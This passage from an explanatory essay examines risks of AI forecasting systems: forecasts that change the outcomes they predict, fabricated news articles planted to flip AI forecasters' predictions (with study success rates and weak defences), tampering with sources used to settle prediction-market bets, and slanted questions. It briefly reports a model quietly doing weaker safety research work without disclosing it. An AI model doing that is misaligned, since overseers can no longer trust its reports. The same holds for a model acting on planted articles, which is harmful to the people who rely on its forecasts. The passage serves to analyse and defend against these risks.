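An organisation can reduce shared error by choosing forecasters partly for how much they differ. That may mean paying several companies and including a system that is slightly less accurate on its own. The organisation can also keep some human forecasters, but according to Astral Codex Ten, a human team costs tens of thousands of dollars and takes several weeks per question. Most organisations could afford this only for their most important decisions.

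### Forecasts that change what they predict

A public forecast can change the event it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces this problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would cause economic activity that made the forecast wrong. Similarly, if a traffic app predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers may switch to it and fill it up. A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. If a video site predicts that people will like a video and therefore displays it prominently, they are more likely to watch it. In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues developed a mathematical framework for studying these effects in machine learning and called the subject performative prediction.

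Suppose a government publishes forecasts of an AI-assisted attack on the power grid, and grid operators strengthen their defences more when the forecast is higher. If *p* is the published probability, the true chance of an attack is

*R*(*p*) = 0.6 − 0.5*p*

Without a warning, the chance is 60%. If the government publishes 60%, the operators respond and the chance falls to 30%, so the forecast looks twice as high as it should have been. If it publishes 30%, the operators do less and the chance is 45%. Only a forecast of 40% matches the resulting chance, because it solves *p* = 0.6 − 0.5*p*, where *p* is the published forecast.

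Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed in 1954 that if the true chance of an event changes without jumps as the published forecast changes, at least one forecast will equal the true chance that results from publishing it. When the true chance, *R*, is plotted against the published one on a square, it forms an unbroken line from the left side to the right, so it must touch the diagonal where the two are equal.

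Publishing an accurate forecast can lead to a worse outcome than publishing an inaccurate one. In the example, publishing 40% leaves a 40% risk of attack, while publishing 100% would cut the risk to 10%. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) argues more generally that calibrated forecasts are always achievable in such cases but not always desirable. An official who wants to prevent attacks has a reason to exaggerate, although operators would presumably stop responding once they noticed.

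The Brier score also stops rewarding honesty. Publishing 40% gives an expected score of 0.2400. Publishing 42.5% lowers the true chance to 38.75%, yet gives a slightly better expected score of about 0.2388, because the outcome is easier to predict when the risk is further from 50%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning about the world as it is. The gain here is tiny, but it could be larger for a forecaster with more influence. Harford quotes Carissa Véliz, who has written a book on prediction and power, as saying that the only sure way to know where people will be tomorrow is to make them be there. An AI company that forecasts its own progress has some of this power, because it also decides how fast to work.

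Forecasts could make an AI race worse in the same way. Suppose a laboratory reads that a rival may soon achieve a breakthrough, so it works faster and cuts back on safety tests. The rival notices and speeds up too. If the true chance of the breakthrough within a year is

*R*(*p*) = 0.2 + 0.6*p*

then it would be 20% without a forecast. Publishing 20% raises it to 32%, and updating the forecast to 32% raises it to 39%. The updates continue until forecast and chance meet at 50%. At that point the forecaster looks perfectly calibrated, although the forecasts have created more than half of the risk. This example is hypothetical, and nobody appears to have measured how much forecasts affect competition between AI laboratories.

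Track records can mislead when forecasts change the events they predict. A warning that leads people to prevent an attack looks like a false alarm, while a forecast of a race looks accurate if it prompts rivals to start racing. An organisation that chooses its forecaster by score may therefore favour one that feeds a race over one that helps prevent attacks.

Training on past outcomes can perpetuate the problem. In the grid example, a forecaster that learns that its 60% warnings come true only 30% of the time will start forecasting 30%. Operators then relax, attacks become more common, and the forecaster raises its estimate again. Each revision halves the distance to 40%, so the forecasts settle there. If operators reacted more than twice as strongly, each revision would overshoot by more than the last. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present a theorem with a similar conclusion, that repeated retraining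 settles down if people respond weakly enough to the model.

A forecaster can avoid some of this by giving separate probabilities for each possible response, such as 60% if operators do nothing and 30% if they strengthen their defences. Only the probability for the response that happened can then be scored. Keeping forecasts secret stops them from influencing the outcome but leaves operators without a warning. Withholding a few warnings at random would show what happens without them, but would leave some targets unprotected.

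### Planted news

AI forecasters search the news, so anyone who can publish a false story may be able to change their forecasts. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) tested this with five recent models from different companies. When one fabricated article was added to the material a model read, 74 to 82% of the forecasts that had pointed the other way switched to the article's side. A genuine article in the same position had about a third of the effect.

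They also rebuilt two leading systems, Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster and xAI's ForecastBench entry, from published descriptions. These systems search widely, which normally makes them more accurate, but it also meant that they found the fake article in about 90% of runs. The table shows how many opposing forecasts switched sides when each system did its own searches:

| Subject | Simple system with one search | AIA Forecaster (rebuilt) | xAI system (rebuilt) |
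|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | 33% | 33% | 41% |
| Sport | 16% | 22% | 26% |
| Politics | 31% | 63% | 74% |
| Economic data | 30% | 46% | 57% |

The test used a fixed archive of a few thousand passages for each period, and a fake article might be harder to find on the open web. But in *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026), forecasters running on small, older models searched an archive of 17.4 million articles and still retrieved the planted ones 84% of the time. One fake article moved 56% of their forecasts across the 50% line, compared with 12% that crossed it by chance when the same forecaster ran twice. In a test with five articles per question, attributing the articles to a major news agency rather than an obscure website made no difference.

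A user might not notice such an attack from the forecaster's average score. Zhang and Stadie chose the direction of each fake article without regard to the outcome, so the articles made some forecasts better and others worse, and average accuracy hardly changed. But Lu and Zhang found that accuracy fell sharply when every article opposed the original forecast. An attacker who cares about one decision needs to change only one forecast, which would barely affect the average.

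The models can't reliably tell fabricated news from genuine news. When Zhang and Stadie asked them whether passages were fabricated, the models flagged the fake ones but also nearly half of the genuine ones. Combining the two strongest published defences stopped small attacks but not larger ones. It also changed 29% of decisions when there was no attack, discarded 39% of genuine news, and needed 48 calls to a language model instead of one. Part of this defence requires control of the news archive, which a system that searches the open web doesn't have.

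Lu and Zhang argue that forecasters need proof of where an article came from, such as a digital signature from the publisher. Restricting their forecaster to 2,000 common publishers did not reduce its accuracy, but the restriction worked only if nobody could fake a publisher's name. It could reduce accuracy on questions that depend on obscure sources, such as the Ethiopian election documents that helped one bot in the Metaculus Cup. Both studies were experiments, and neither describes a real attack on an AI forecaster.

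### Tampering with the answer

People have tried to influence the sources used to settle bets. In March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, a war correspondent at the Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near Jerusalem. On the prediction market Polymarket, people had bet more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, according to Fabian's account, *86 minutes left. You are the only one responsible for your life*. An interception would not count as a strike, so those who had bet on "no" stood to gain if Fabian changed his report to say the missile had been intercepted. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes messages that threatened Fabian's life and family.

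Other cases involved the data used to settle bets. In November 2025 someone made an unauthorised edit to a map of the war in Ukraine, showing a false Russian advance on the city of Myrnohrad. 404 Media reported that the advance disappeared after a Polymarket bet resolved on the basis of the map. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that France's weather service filed a police complaint in April 2026 over suspected tampering with a weather station. Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) adds that a trader had made thousands of dollars from an unusual temperature spike at the station, which is at Charles de Gaulle Airport.

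A false resolution can affect the market prices that many AI forecasters read, the resolved questions they train on and the scores they advertise, although none of these people appear to have been trying to mislead an AI forecaster. The Institute for the Study of War, which produces the Ukraine map, now marks it as provisional while staff are editing it. Markets that wait for the final version are harder to cheat but take longer to settle. Requiring two independent sources would also help, but it would lead to more disputes when the sources disagree.

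Astral Codex Ten considers threats against journalists rare and worries more about traders who exploit gaps between a question's wording and its obvious meaning. The market price then reflects the wording and will mislead an official who reads it as a forecast of the event itself. A private AI forecaster has no bet to win, so users can ask it to answer the question they meant, but there may then be no way to score the answer.

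### Interested questions and slanted advice

Someone who wants a particular decision can mislead with accurate forecasts by choosing the questions. A company that opposes an AI safety rule could ask whether an AI system will cause more than 100 deaths in a single incident within a year. A campaigner for the rule could ask whether any news outlet will report a security breach involving an AI agent. The forecasts might be 1% and 95%, and both could be correct, but a minister couldn't learn from either how much the rule would help. This argument rests on how forecasting works, and no measured case supports it. A ministry could let both sides nominate questions and publish every forecast it receives, but this would take longer and give officials more to read.

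Advisers may also slant their own forecasts to offset what they expect an AI to forecast. Suppose an adviser believes the chance of a threat is 30% and expects the minister's AI assistant to forecast 50%. If the minister will average the two forecasts, the adviser can report 10% to bring the average down to 30%. But a minister who never consults the assistant is left with 10%, which is too low for the ministry in the earlier example to buy its safeguard. Liu and Sinchaisri tried a simple version of this strategy in their game. It reduced people's average error but did not eliminate it, partly because people also gave weight to their own first estimates. Advisers and officials could avoid the problem by agreeing beforehand which AI forecasts they will both see.

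An AI forecaster may be less reliable on questions about AI. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done weaker work on some safety research without disclosing it, though nobody has shown that this happens in forecasting. Organisations could check by comparing a forecaster's accuracy on AI questions with its accuracy on equally difficult questions about other subjects, and by using models from more than one developer.

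### Unequal access and misuse

Forethought warns that the richest users could outmanoeuvre others, but that would happen only if forecasts keep improving as users spend more on computing. So far, paying for more runs of the same system has brought small and shrinking gains, as expected when the runs share errors. Good forecasts are also fairly cheap. Astral Codex Ten paid $8 for the forecast about colds, which cited 212 sources and took five minutes.

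Rich users may gain more by asking many more questions. One founder told Astral Codex Ten that an AI forecaster had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. The blogger attributes such profits partly to speed, because an AI system can bet on hundreds of markets a week, while a person may need several hours for each. The founder did not expect to repeat the result, because the system had already made the easy profits and competitors had arrived. If the self-reported figure is right, an early user profited at the expense of slower traders.

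Something similar could happen in politics. At $8 each, 10,000 forecasts of how officials would respond to different proposals would cost $80,000. A large company could easily pay that to plan a lobbying campaign, but a small charity probably couldn't. Forethought also worries that forecasting and scenario tools would help people scheme, including by planning illegal acts that benefit them at others' expense. These are arguments about what could happen. Forethought thinks the tools would do more good than harm, but calls this a judgement call worth revisiting.

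Forethought favours distributing the tools widely because that makes people harder to outmanoeuvre, but wide distribution also gives the tools to more people who might misuse them. If everyone relies on the same public forecaster, a planted article can mislead them all at once, and their combined reaction is more likely to change the outcome. Governments or charities could reduce the danger of a shared mistake by funding several public forecasters that use different models and sources. That would cost more than funding one, and users would sometimes have to decide which forecast to believe.
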